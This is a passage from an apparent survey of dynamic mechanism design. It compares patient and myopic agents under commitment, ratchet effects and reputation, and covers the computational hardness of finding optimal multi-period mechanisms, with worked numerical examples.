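| Buyer's δ | Equal odds, with or without commitment | Three in four have a high value, no commitment | Three in four have a high value, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.875 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

Without the ability to commit, the seller earns the same from a myopic buyer but 0.5 less from a fully patient one. The seller's gain from facing a myopic buyer instead of a fully patient one therefore grows from 0.25 to 0.75.

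### How much patience it takes to hide

In Freixas and colleagues' model, a planner offers a firm a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit produced. The firm's productivity is high or low, and only the firm knows which. A productive firm can hide its productivity by producing as little as an unproductive one. It then loses some profit in the first period but gets easier terms in the second.

In the 1983 version of the paper, Freixas and colleagues work out an example in which the cost of production rises with the square of output. Suppose that the productive firm is twice as productive as the other, that the two types are equally likely, and that each dollar paid to the firm costs society an extra 50 cents to raise. The planner's best bonus for a single period then has these effects in the first of two periods:

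- If δ is at most 0.405, the productive firm produces its normal output and reveals itself.
- If δ is between 0.405 and 0.5, it sometimes hides.
- If δ is 0.5 or more, it always hides.

If the firm is impatient enough, the planner can offer the bonus that would be best in a one-period relationship and still learn the firm's type. The planner may have to offer a more patient firm a larger bonus, so that the firm forfeits more money by hiding its type. The planner may also set terms that make an unproductive firm shut down for the first period, even if the planner would want both types to produce in a one-period relationship.

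Hiding is harder to prevent when productivity can take any value in a range. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985 working paper, published 1988) studies a regulator who sees a firm's costs but not its efficiency or effort. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme can get every type of firm to reveal its efficiency. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses little today, because the choice it imitates is close to its own best choice, but its gain tomorrow is proportional to the size of the lie. For example, if a lie of size x reduces profit by x² now and raises it by δx later, every lie smaller than δ is profitable.

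If the regulator paid efficient firms more for revealing themselves, a less efficient firm could work hard for one period, collect the higher payment and quit. The proof requires δ to be above zero, so the result covers every firm except a myopic one. In the example with x², however, a firm with a very low δ gains only from very small lies.

A regulator that could commit would use the best one-period scheme twice and ignore what it learned in the first period. Laffont and Tirole argue that regulators often cannot commit, because one administration cannot bind the next and because nobody can fully describe future tasks in a contract.

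### Many rounds

In a longer relationship, a buyer who reveals a high value faces higher prices in many later rounds. Suppose the buyer's value is 2 or 1, with equal odds, and the relationship lasts 100 rounds. By posing as a low-value buyer in the first round, a high-value buyer saves 1 in each of the other 99, a total of about δ/(1 − δ) when discounted to the first round. The seller must therefore set a first price of at most 2 − δ/(1 − δ) to get the buyer to reveal a value of 2 immediately.

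When δ is below ½, this price is above 1, so low-value buyers refuse it and the seller learns the buyer's value. When δ is above ½, the price would have to be below 1, and everyone would accept it. The seller then can't learn the buyer's value until so few rounds remain that buyers gain little by hiding it.

| Buyer's δ | Seller's prices | Revenue over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 at first, then 2 or 1 | 149.5 |
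| 0.4 | 1.33 at first, then 2 or 1 | 149.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 for 97 rounds, then 1.04, then 2 or 1 | 100.5 |
| 1 | 1 throughout | 100 |

When δ is 0.6, the ability to commit would be worth about 48 to the seller. The seller could charge just over 1 in the first round and promise anyone who buys a price of about 1.17 in round two and 2 afterwards. Buyers who refuse would pay 1 from then on. High-value buyers would accept, and the seller would earn about 148.6. Without commitment, the seller can't promise the round-two discount of 0.83, because by then it would know that the buyer could pay 2 and would charge that.

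A seller who cannot commit charges the buyer's lowest possible value in all but the last few rounds, according to the summary of earlier results in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole showed this for a buyer with two possible values in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (1988), and Klaus Schmidt extended it to any finite number of values. If three buyers in four have a value of 2 and the rest have a value of 1, a seller who cannot commit earns about 1 per round over a long relationship, while one who can commit could earn 1.5. In Schmidt's *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* (1993), the seller instead has private information about its own costs. Until very near the end, it can credibly refuse any price below the highest cost it might have. This holds whenever the seller's discount factor is above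 0.5, so the result again depends on whether the party with private information is patient enough not to reveal it.

The loss is greatest when the buyer's value might be close to zero. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and nobody discounts, a committed seller earns 0.25 per round by always charging 0.5. An uncommitted seller's total revenue never exceeds a fixed amount, however many rounds there are. Devanur, Peres and Sivan, who wrote *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, show that a limited promise helps. If the seller can promise not to raise the price after a purchase, its revenue over n rounds, R_n, follows the recursion

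R_n = (1 + 2R_{n−1})² / [4(1 + R_{n−1})], with R₁ = ¼.

This grows roughly as √(n/2). The table compares it with the revenue from a myopic buyer. In that case, the seller uses the a²/2 menu once, as in the discussion of price learning, then charges the buyer's exact value. An uncommitted seller can do this because it would want to charge the exact value anyway.

| Rounds | Myopic buyer, no commitment | Patient buyer, full commitment | Patient buyer, promise not to raise the price |
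|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 49.7 | 25 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 499.7 | 250 | 21.4 |

The limited promise prevents the ratchet effect, but the seller can still cut the price after a refusal. With 100 rounds to go, the seller opens at a price of about 0.12, and only buyers with values above 0.93 accept, while the rest wait for a lower price.

A seller of durable goods has the same problem. Someone who buys a machine outright can't be charged more for it later, but the seller is tempted to offer a lower price to those who haven't bought. In a lecture note on Hart and Tirole's paper, Liang ranks the seller's profits when high values are common enough that a committed seller would charge the high price. The seller earns the most with commitment, less by selling without commitment, and less still by renting without commitment, where the ratchet effect applies. With a long-term rental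 contract that both sides may later agree to change, the seller earns as much as by selling. If the seller cannot recognize returning customers, renting is as profitable as it would be with commitment, because the seller has no purchase history to exploit.

### Promises that need not be kept

The ratchet effect discourages a patient agent from revealing information. Lack of commitment also weakens the principal's main advantage with a patient agent, the ability to reward it later.

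In the earlier example of a good that costs 3 to supply, the principal gained 0.25 by offering a fully patient agent one unit to use in either of two rounds. But by round two that unit is worth only 2.5 on average, less than it costs, so a principal who is free to withdraw the offer will do so. The agent expects this and claims the unit in round one. The principal therefore does best to offer nothing and gets 0, the same as from a myopic agent.

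Taking away commitment can reverse the ranking in the coin game. In this game, the agent wants both of the principal's guesses to be wrong, and a correct second guess is worth x. With a patient agent, a committed principal gets 1 by deliberately guessing wrong in round two. The principal can't expect to be right more than once in total, because a patient agent can always report at random.

A principal that cannot commit never guesses wrong on purpose. With a patient agent, it is right at least half the time in round two and therefore at most half the time in round one, so it gets at most ½ + x/2. A myopic agent still yields ½ + x, because the principal can make its first guess and then ask which way up the coin is. Without commitment, the myopic agent is therefore worth more whenever x is above zero, whereas with commitment it is worth more only when x is above one-half.

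The same reason applies beyond this game. A myopic agent's choices today don't depend on what the principal will do tomorrow, so the principal loses nothing by making a new plan each period, as long as it keeps its word within the period. With a patient agent, any plan the principal would later want to change is at risk. Some promises survive because the principal would lose the relationship by breaking them, as in Radner's reviews and in the self-enforcing contracts that can cycle. The risk of losing its reputation can also give a principal reason to keep a promise.

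### Reputation with myopic agents

Suppose an employer hires a new worker each year. The employer decides whether to spend 1 on support while the worker decides whether to work hard. Hard work is worth 3 to the employer. The worker gains 1 from working hard with support, loses 1 from working hard without it, and gets 0 from not working hard. In a single year, the employer saves 1 by not providing support, whatever the worker does, so the worker doesn't work hard and both get 0. If the employer could commit to providing support, the worker would work hard and the employer would get 2.

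*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) shows that a patient employer can get close to 2 without commitment if workers see some chance, however small, that the employer is a type who always provides support. An ordinary employer can then imitate that type.

The proof limits how often workers can be surprised. Suppose they initially think there is a 1% chance that the employer is the committed type. A worker will work hard if they think the chance of support is at least one-half. If they think it is lower and the employer provides support anyway, the probability of the committed type at least doubles by Bayes' rule. Six surprises raise it from 1% to at least 64%. A seventh is impossible, because workers would then think support more likely than not. The employer therefore has at most six bad years, in each of which it loses 1, and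 gets 2 in every other year.

In general, let μ be the initial probability of the committed type and π the belief above which the short-lived players respond as the long-lived player wants. There are at most k = ln μ / ln π bad periods. If δ_P is the long-lived player's discount factor, its average payoff in any equilibrium is at least

(1 − δ_P^k) × (worst payoff) + δ_P^k × (payoff with commitment).

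The employer's guarantee is 3δ_P⁶ − 1, which is 0.59 when δ_P is 0.9, 1.82 when it is 0.99 and 1.98 when it is 0.999. The guarantee is remarkable because a wide range of payoffs is possible when everyone is sure of the long-lived player's type, as Manea points out in *Reputation*. In this example, it is then possible that nobody ever works hard and the employer gets 0.

The result needs some adjustment if workers choose first and the employer can support only those who work hard. When nobody works hard, nobody can find out whether the employer would have provided support.

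### Reputation with patient agents

A patient agent may not respond as the principal wants, even if it expects the principal to keep a promise. *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1992) gives an example in which the principal would get 10 per period if it could commit to cooperating. In one equilibrium, the principal always cooperates, but the agent does not cooperate once every 20 periods. The principal therefore averages 9.5 per period, however patient it is.

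A myopic agent would cooperate in every period. The patient agent does not cooperate in the twentieth period because there is a 10% chance that the principal is a type that would respond to any change in the pattern by never cooperating again. The agent sees only how the principal responds to the expected pattern, so it never learns how the principal would respond to a change.

Schmidt proves that the guarantee holds again when the principal's committed action holds the agent to the lowest payoff anyone can force on it. The agent then has nothing to fear from responding as the principal wants. Schmidt calls a game that meets this condition a game of conflicting interests and shows that the condition is also necessary, leaving aside trivial games in which commitment has no value.

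A reputation for charging a buyer's full value meets the condition, because the buyer gains nothing whether they buy or not. The employer's reputation for support does not meet it, because a worker gets 1 with support but can be held to 0. Schmidt's result therefore helps a principal who wants to be known as tough, but it can't replace the generous promises that make patient agents valuable.

Even in a game of conflicting interests, the principal must be patient enough relative to the agent. An agent may accept a loss now to test whether the principal will give in. Suppose a test lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and could later raise it by at most 2 per period. If the agent's discount factor δ is 0.9, the test can't be worthwhile when the gains start more than 28 periods away. If δ is 0.99, it could be worthwhile even when they start 527 periods away. A more patient agent will therefore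 keep testing for longer, and the principal needs more patience to outlast it.

Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas found that the principal also gets its commitment payoff in such games when neither side discounts. But Schmidt reports that in some games of conflicting interests, the principal falls short of that payoff even as both discount factors approach 1, because it isn't sufficiently more patient than the agent.

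*Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) restores the guarantee for a much wider class of games by assuming that the principal sees only a noisy signal of what the agent did. The principal will then sometimes reward or punish the agent by mistake, so the agent learns how the principal responds to every kind of result, including results the agent would never have caused on purpose. A sufficiently patient principal can get almost as much as it could by committing to any plan of rewards and punishments, provided the agent initially believes there is some chance that the principal is committed to that plan.

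Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one side cooperates, it gets −1 and the other gets 2. Each intended action has a small chance, ε, of turning into its opposite. A patient agent will cooperate all the time with a principal who cooperates only half the time, because the principal would punish it for stopping. The principal can therefore get close to 1.5 − 2ε, or 1.4 if ε is 5%. A myopic agent never chooses to cooperate, so the principal gets only 0.05, which comes entirely from errors.

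A patient agent can therefore be worth much more than a myopic one even without commitment, but only if the principal is much more patient than the agent. The less noise there is, the more patient the principal has to be. Celentani and colleagues suggest that this fits a principal who deals with many similar agents, each of whom can see how it treated the others. Such a principal has far more future dealings at stake than any one agent does. A principal with only one agent, or one whose past conduct new agents can't see, has less reason to keep its promises, so a patient agent has less reason to believe them.

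## How patience affects the computation of the best mechanism

A principal who can commit to a mechanism must still work out which one to choose. The two-round examples took only a few lines of algebra, but Vanunts and Drutsa's seller would need more than a million prices for twenty rounds. If the best mechanism for a patient agent is much harder to compute than the best one for a myopic agent, the principal may be unable to find it, and so may do better with the myopic agent even where the patient one would be better in theory.

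Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. If the time grows with the square of the number of periods, doubling the periods multiplies it by four. If the time grows exponentially, each additional period multiplies it, and the computation soon takes too long for long relationships. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve every problem in a large class called NP, which includes many well-known scheduling and routing problems. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist. An algorithm that can't find the best mechanism may still guarantee a share of the best payoff, called the approximation factor, so a factor of 0.9 guarantees at least 90% of that payoff.

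### A linear program for every level of patience

Zhang and Conitzer find the best mechanism by linear programming, a standard method for choosing numbers that maximize a weighted sum while obeying limits that are also weighted sums. Software can solve linear programs in polynomial time. The obvious numbers to choose would be the probabilities of each action after each history. But the payoff in year two would then contain products of year-one and year-two probabilities, which a linear program can't handle. Zhang and Conitzer avoid the products by working with the overall probability of each sequence of events. Their variables are:

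- x(h, s, a): the probability that history h occurs, the agent then reports state s, and the principal takes action a;
- z(h, s): the probability of reaching history h and report s, which is the sum of x(h, s, a) over all actions;
- y(h, s): the payment at that point, multiplied by z(h, s);
- u(h, s): the agent's payoff from that point on if it is honest, multiplied by z(h, s);
- u(h, s, s′): the agent's payoff from that point on if the state is s but it reports s′ and is honest afterwards, multiplied by z(h, s′).

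The flow constraints keep the probabilities consistent from one period to the next. If P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, then

z(h + (s, a), s′) = P(s′ | s, a) × x(h, s, a).

The incentive constraints require that

u(h, s) ≥ k × u(h, s, s′) for every history h, state s and false report s′.

Here k is the probability of s divided by the probability of s′, given the previous state and action. It corrects for the different multipliers on the two sides.

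These constraints rule out only a single lie followed by honesty, but this is enough to deter plans with several lies. Only honesty follows the last lie in such a plan, so the agent loses nothing by dropping it. The lie before it then becomes the last, and the agent can drop that one too, and so on back to the first. The argument requires that an agent who has already lied also prefers honesty from then on. Some lies produce sequences of reports that an honest agent could never produce. Zhang and Conitzer give these sequences an artificial probability so that the constraints cover them, but leave them out of the principal's and the agent's payoffs.

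The agent's discount factor δ discounts later payoffs in u(h, s) and multiplies everything that follows the lie in u(h, s, s′). The principal's payoff doesn't contain δ, so the same program finds the best mechanism for each level of the agent's patience while holding the principal's patience fixed.

The program may choose lotteries over actions. If the principal has to avoid lotteries, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard even for a single period. For that case, Zhang and Conitzer suggest commercial solvers, which often exploit the structure of real problems but can't guarantee a quick answer.

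The program grows quickly with the number of periods because it needs separate variables for every possible history. With two states and two actions, it has 20 action probabilities for two periods, about 1.4 million for ten, and about 1.5 trillion for twenty. In general, its running time is polynomial only if the number of periods is fixed.

### Why long relationships are hard

Zhang and Conitzer prove that, with a patient agent and a horizon of any length, it is NP-hard to guarantee the principal more than 7/8 of the best payoff. An algorithm that finds the best mechanism without listing every history is therefore very unlikely to exist.

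The proof turns a logic puzzle, maximum satisfiability, into a relationship between a principal and an agent. The puzzle has a list of clauses, such as "A or not B", and the goal is to set each variable to true or false so that as many clauses as possible are satisfied. In the relationship, the state is one of these clauses, picked at random, and only the agent sees it. Each period stands for a variable, which the principal sets to true or false. The principal gets 1 when its choices first satisfy the clause, and the agent wants to prevent this.

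Suppose the clauses are "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". Any pair of values satisfies exactly three of the four. Because a patient agent's interests are completely opposed to the principal's, the principal can do no better than ignore the reports. It therefore chooses one value for A and one for B, and gets ¾ on average. This choice is easy with two variables, but with hundreds, finding the best mechanism means solving the puzzle.

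In the same relationship, the principal's problem is easy if the agent is myopic. As in the coin game, the principal can get an honest report by ignoring the report in the first period. The principal then sets B to satisfy the reported clause and gets a payoff of 1. With more variables, this works for every clause that mentions a variable after the first. A patient agent's reports are useless, so the principal has to plan without knowing the state.

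The figure of 7/8 comes from a theorem by Johan Håstad about the puzzle. If every clause mentions three different variables, random values satisfy each clause with probability 7/8. In hard cases of this form, a principal who tosses a coin each period therefore loses at most an eighth of the best payoff on average. The theorem doesn't imply that the principal can always get 7/8, and other environments could be worse. It also concerns the worst case, in which the number of states grows with the number of periods. The best mechanism can be much easier to compute in relationships with more structure, as Guo and Hörner's running balance shows.

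### One small problem at a time for a myopic agent

Zhang and Conitzer prove that with a myopic agent, the best mechanism needs only the date, the previous state and action, and the current report. If two histories end with the same state and action, the odds of every future state are the same after both, and so are the agent's incentives, because it considers only the current period. If the principal does better after one of these histories, it can treat the agent the same way after the other. This change can't make the agent lie in an earlier period, because the agent ignored later periods when it reported.

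This argument fails for a patient agent, because the principal rewards earlier honesty by treating the agent differently after different histories. Even with a myopic agent, the principal should remember the previous state, because it helps to predict the current one and the agent can no longer change its report of it.

The algorithm works backwards from the last period:

1. For each possible combination of previous state and action, work out the odds of each current state, then find the best one-period mechanism for those odds.
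2. Move back one period. Add the expected payoff from the periods already solved to the principal's value for each action, leave the agent's values as they are, and solve the one-period problems again.
3. Continue until the first period.

A two-year version of the research group example shows how this works. The group is equally likely to be thriving or struggling in year one, and each year the company can allow it an intern. An intern gives the company a payoff of 4 if the group is struggling and -2 if it is thriving. The group gets 1 from an intern in either case, and there are no payments. A struggling group without an intern has an 80% chance of struggling the next year. In every other case, the chance is 20%.

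A myopic group always gives whichever report is likelier to bring an intern this year. Within a single year, the company must therefore treat both reports alike. For year two, the algorithm solves four problems:

| What happened in year one | Chance of struggling in year two | Company's average gain from an intern | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling, no intern | 80% | 2.8 | Intern |
| Struggling, intern | 20% | −0.8 | No intern |
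| Thriving, no intern | 20% | −0.8 | No intern |
| Thriving, intern | 20% | −0.8 | No intern |

The algorithm then adds these results to the company's values for year one. With a struggling group, allowing an intern is worth 4 + 0 and refusing is worth 0 + 2.8. With a thriving group, allowing an intern is worth −2 + 0 and refusing is worth 0. Because the company must treat both reports alike, allowing an intern yields ½(4 − 2) = 1, and refusing yields ½(2.8 + 0) = 1.4.

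The company therefore refuses an intern in year one and allows one in year two only if the group reported trouble in year one. A company that considered only year one would allow the intern immediately. The company that waits gets an honest report that it can use a year later.

A patient group would claim to be struggling to get the intern in year two. The best mechanism for a fully patient group offers it one intern whatever it reports, this year if it reports trouble and next year if it doesn't. The group then has no reason to lie, and the company gets ½(4) + ½(−0.8) = 1.6. In this example, the company does slightly better with a patient group than with a myopic one, although both results are well below the first-best of 2.8.

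With two states and two actions, the backward algorithm solves one small problem for the first period and four for each later period. Twenty periods therefore require 77 problems, each with four probabilities to choose. The running time grows linearly with the number of periods, so the principal can find the best mechanism for a myopic agent even in a very long relationship.

### Mechanisms without memory

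When the agent is always honest, the principal doesn't need to remember the past, because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. A memoryless mechanism is also much shorter than one that lists every history. But in the research example, a memoryless company gets only 1 from either kind of group, because its decision in year two can't depend on the report from year one.

Zhang and Conitzer prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large whether the agent is patient or myopic. For the myopic agent, they use their guessing game with n states. If the principal can't remember the first report, its payoff falls from 1 to 1/n.

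In their example for a patient agent, the agent can gain from some lies under their mechanism. A small change fixes this. Suppose the state is one of n equally likely numbers and stays the same for two rounds. The principal names a number in each round. The principal gets 1 if the first number matches the state and doesn't care about the second. The agent gets 1 if the first number doesn't match the state and 1 if the second does.

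The principal can commit to naming the first reported number in both rounds. An honest agent then gets a payoff of 1 in round two and a liar gets 1 in round one, so the agent has no reason to lie and the principal gets 1. If the mechanism has no memory, the second number can't depend on the first report, so lying in round one doesn't reduce the agent's payoff in round two, and the principal can get only 1/n.

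Memoryless mechanisms aren't easier to find either. Zhang and Conitzer show that guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the best memoryless payoff is NP-hard, even with a myopic agent. In their proof, the myopic agent slightly prefers the same action in every state, so the principal must treat all current reports alike. A memoryless mechanism can't use earlier reports, so the principal again has to choose one value for each variable in the puzzle. With a myopic agent, the problem therefore becomes easy when the mechanism can remember one previous state and action.

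### When the principal controls only information

The agent's patience matters even more in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, where the principal advises an agent who chooses the actions. Both see the state, but only the principal sees an additional piece of information, drawn anew each period. They interact over infinitely many periods, and the principal's advice can depend only on the current state and this information.

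A myopic agent follows advice if the recommended action is best for it now, given what the advice reveals. The principal can check this condition separately in each state, so it can plan as if it chose the agent's actions itself, subject to that condition. The set of allowed choices is infinite, but linear constraints describe it, and an algorithm can find the best strategy in polynomial time.

A far-sighted agent also considers what the principal will reveal in other states, so the principal can't treat the states separately. The paper proves that if the principal has something to reveal in λ states, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/λ of the largest possible gain over staying silent, unless P = NP.

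The proof uses a network of places. The principal wants the agent to visit a place and then leave the network, and must offer information at that place to attract the agent. But if the principal also offers information at a neighbouring place, a far-sighted agent will go there instead of leaving. The principal must therefore choose a set of places in which no two are neighbours, and finding the largest such set is NP-hard.

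This result holds for any fixed discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so even a little patience makes the problem hard in the worst case. However, the proof sets the agent's rewards according to δ, so that even a slightly patient agent finds the neighbouring places tempting. It doesn't show that a little patience makes the problem hard in a typical principal-agent relationship.

The principal can avoid the difficulty by settling for a suboptimal strategy. Suppose an agent plans ahead but expects no further advice. Its future payoff from each action then doesn't depend on the principal's strategy. It behaves like a myopic agent whose immediate rewards include that future payoff, so the algorithm for myopic agents applies. A far-sighted agent that does expect further advice will follow the same strategy's advice if the principal threatens to stop all advice after any disobedience, as in the paper's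 experiments.

### Storing promises instead of histories

The threat works because the principal remembers whether the agent has obeyed. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in a relationship with a fixed number of periods, memoryless advice is still NP-hard to optimize, even approximately, but a principal with a better kind of memory can come close to the best possible payoff. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a planning problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) Memory can also raise the principal's payoff, because it lets the principal save valuable advice for an agent who has just passed up a good opportunity, rather than also giving it to one who reached the same state without giving anything up.

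Bernasconi and colleagues have the principal remember one number, the agent's promised utility, as Guo and Hörner's principal does. Remembering whole histories would bring back the exponential growth. In each period, the advice depends on the state, the principal's private information and the current promise. The principal also makes a new promise for each state that might come next. If it always keeps its promises, it can check the agent's incentives one period at a time, because the new promises are all the agent needs to know about the future.

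The algorithm rounds the promises to a grid and works backwards, finding the principal's best payoff for each state and promise. Suppose there are two states and twenty periods, and the agent can get at most 1 in each period. With promises in steps of 0.01, the algorithm fills in about 80,000 entries. Rounding makes the promises slightly inaccurate, so the agent may gain a small amount, ε, by disobeying. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε.

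*Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to a principal who pays for hidden effort, seeing each new state but not the action that led to it. Memoryless contracts are again worse than the best contract and NP-hard to optimize, even approximately. Without memory, the principal can't tell which route the agent took to a state, so it can't withhold later pay for taking the wrong one.

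Bollini and colleagues also remove the agent's remaining reason to disobey. They keep a fraction 1 − √ε of each payment and add a fraction √ε of the principal's reward. A single period shows why this works. For an action a, let r(a), p(a) and c(a) be the average reward, the original payment and the agent's cost. Under the new contract, the agent gets

p(a) − c(a) + √ε[r(a) − p(a)].

Suppose the agent now prefers another action, a′, to the recommended action a. Under the original contract, the switch could gain it at most ε. The new term must therefore fall by no more than ε, which means that

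r(a′) − p(a′) ≥ r(a) − p(a) − √ε.

The switch reduces the principal's original profit by at most √ε. If rewards are at most 1 per period, the share given to the agent reduces profit by at most another √ε per period. The total loss over H periods is therefore at most (H + 1)√ε. For example, if H is 10 and ε is one-millionth, the loss is at most 0.011. The algorithm then changes its recommendations to the actions the agent prefers. The guarantee holds however the agent breaks ties.

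Gan and colleagues handle a more general model, in which both sides may have private information and both may act. For each possible previous state and pair of actions, their algorithm computes which pairs of payoffs the principal and the agent can get from then on. The algorithm rounds only the principal's payoffs and keeps the agent's exact, so the agent has no reason to lie or disobey. The principal never has to write out the whole mechanism. It starts with a target pair of payoffs, then works out the current step and the next targets as it goes, based on what has happened.

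### Which assumptions make the difference

These positive results are consistent with the hardness results because they allow memory and a small loss and, most importantly, assume that the principal learns more. The table compares what they require.

| Work | What the principal sees | What it can remember | Result for a far-sighted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Conitzer | Only the agent's reports | Everything | NP-hard to guarantee more than 7/8 in long relationships |
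| *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* | The state and its private information | Nothing, or a fixed number of periods | NP-hard to guarantee more than a tiny share |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | The state, its private information and the agent's actions | A promise | Almost the best payoff in polynomial time |
| Bollini and colleagues | The state, but not the agent's actions | A promise | Almost the best payoff in polynomial time |
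| Gan and colleagues | Its own observations at first, then everything after each period | Target payoffs and the last state and actions | Almost the best payoff in polynomial time |

For persuasion, adding memory is enough, because both sides already see the state. In Zhang and Conitzer's model, the principal already has unlimited memory but never sees the state. Gan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming "hindsight observability", meaning that at the end of each period both sides learn everything that happened in it. If the principal in the four-clause example learned the clause after setting A, it could get 1 from a patient agent too.

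Both the principal and the agent need this information. Gan and colleagues show that if the agent stays uninformed, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as difficult as NP-hard, even when the principal sees everything. For example, when their interests are completely opposed, a principal advising an uninformed agent does best to say nothing. But to compute its own payoff, the principal must still predict the agent's best plan, which means solving the agent's hard problem of planning without seeing the state.

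A single promise works when the agent starts each period knowing no more than the principal about what is likely to happen next. In Bollini and colleagues' model, the agent's past actions are secret, but both sides see the resulting state. Guo and Hörner's simplest model also meets the condition, because each value is independent of the previous one. In Zhang and Conitzer's model, however, an agent who lied last period may know that the principal is wrong about this period's odds. The same plan for the future can then be worth different amounts to an honest agent and a liar, so one number can't describe its value to both.

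If the company learned at the end of each year how the research had gone, it could therefore find a nearly optimal mechanism for a patient group as well as for a myopic one. Its choice between the two groups would depend on what each mechanism yields. If it never learns how the research went, and the relationship is long, it may have to accept a weaker mechanism for the patient group.

The problem can be even simpler without private information. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, describes a pay scheme that depends on the whole history and gets the agent to follow the principal's plan with maximum efficiency. If pay doesn't depend on history, an agent who looks further ahead than the principal may deviate early to change later plans. In one example, this benefits both.

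### Messages to several agents

Sun and Nayyar (2025), in *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems*, study a principal who sends private messages to several agents and wants each to follow a particular strategy. Their method also works backwards, solving one linear program for each date and each possible set of commonly known facts. It finds the principal's best messaging strategy when the agents are myopic, but when they are far-sighted, it finds one that meets the incentive constraints and may not be the best.

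This is because the method chooses tomorrow's messages to suit the principal tomorrow. When agents are far-sighted, that choice also fixes the future payoffs that should motivate them today. The same problem arises if the company in the research example plans backwards for a patient group. In year two, it would give an intern only to a group that had reported trouble and had no intern in year one. A group could then always get an intern by reporting trouble, so the company would have to give a thriving group an intern in year one to keep it honest. This plan yields 1, while the best mechanism yields 1.6 by promising a thriving group an intern that the company won't want to provide when the time comes.

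Sun and Nayyar assume that the facts everyone knows determine the probabilities of the current state and of each side's private information, whatever strategies the parties use. This holds, for example, if everyone learns the state, actions and messages one period late. The number of linear programs can still grow rapidly with the horizon, because the facts everyone knows may include the whole history. Under additional conditions, the principal can combine all the histories that lead to the same probabilities and solve only one program for each date and probability distribution.

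## Agents who do not discount at a known, constant rate

The best prices in the two-round sale depended on the buyer's discount factor, δ, so a seller who misjudges δ badly can lose more than it hoped to gain. In that example, values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the seller's own discount factor is ½. The best posted prices for a myopic buyer are 6/11 in round one, then 6/11 again after a purchase or 3/11 after a refusal. But suppose the buyer turns out to be fully patient. With a value of v, buying twice is worth 2(v − 6/11) and waiting for the lower price is worth v − 3/11, so the buyer accepts the first price only if v is at least 9/11. The seller earns

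(2/11)(1.5 × 6/11) + (6/11)(½ × 3/11) = 27/121,

or about 0.223. The opposite mistake costs even more. The "big deal" for a fully patient buyer charges 1 in round one for both units, or 0.5 in round two after a refusal. A myopic buyer never pays 1 for a unit worth less, so the seller collects only the second payment.

| Seller's prices | Revenue from a myopic buyer | Revenue from a fully patient buyer |
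|---|---|---|
| Best for a myopic buyer | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| Best for a fully patient buyer | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 in each round | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If these are the only two possible buyers, the constant price is the best of the three unless the seller is at least 82% sure that the buyer is myopic or at least two-thirds sure that the buyer is patient.

The seller can also offer a choice that reveals how patient a buyer is. Suppose the seller charges 0.5 in each round but also offers both units for 0.9 in advance. Only buyers with a δ of at least 0.8 prefer to pay in advance. The seller earns at least 0.45 from them and still earns 0.375 from everyone else, without needing to know any buyer's δ beforehand.

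Advance payment requires a seller who keeps promises. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* studies a seller who cannot commit and faces an unknown mix of myopic and forward-looking buyers. Over two rounds without discounting, the seller earns 0.571 if all buyers are myopic and 0.45 if all look ahead. But if only one buyer in ten is myopic, revenue falls slightly below the second figure, to about 0.447. Myopic buyers refuse only when the price exceeds their value, so their presence makes a refusal better evidence of a low value, and forward-looking buyers can exploit this by refusing more often.

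The effect is different in an endless relationship. There is an equilibrium in which the seller gives the good away forever if every buyer looks ahead, δ is at least ½ and values can be close to zero. This equilibrium disappears if some buyers are myopic. In a natural family of other equilibria, the seller earns a constant fraction of what it could earn with commitment, for any δ bounded away from 1 and however few buyers are myopic.

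### One mechanism for every level of foresight

In *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior*, Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues (2018) look for a single mechanism that works reasonably well whatever the buyer's foresight. Their buyers differ in how many rounds they consider rather than in their discount factor δ. A "k-lookahead" buyer gives equal weight to the current round and each of the next k rounds, so a myopic buyer has k = 0. The buyer draws a new value in each round from a known distribution with mean μ.

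The seller picks a number ε between 0 and 1, then follows these rules:

1. The buyer starts in good standing. A buyer in good standing gets the good in every round and pays whatever it bids.
2. If the average of these bids falls below (1 − ε)μ, the buyer loses its good standing.
3. To regain it, the buyer must bid at least Myerson's price, the best price for a single sale. The seller accepts such a bid with probability ε/(2 − ε), and acceptance gives the buyer a clean record.

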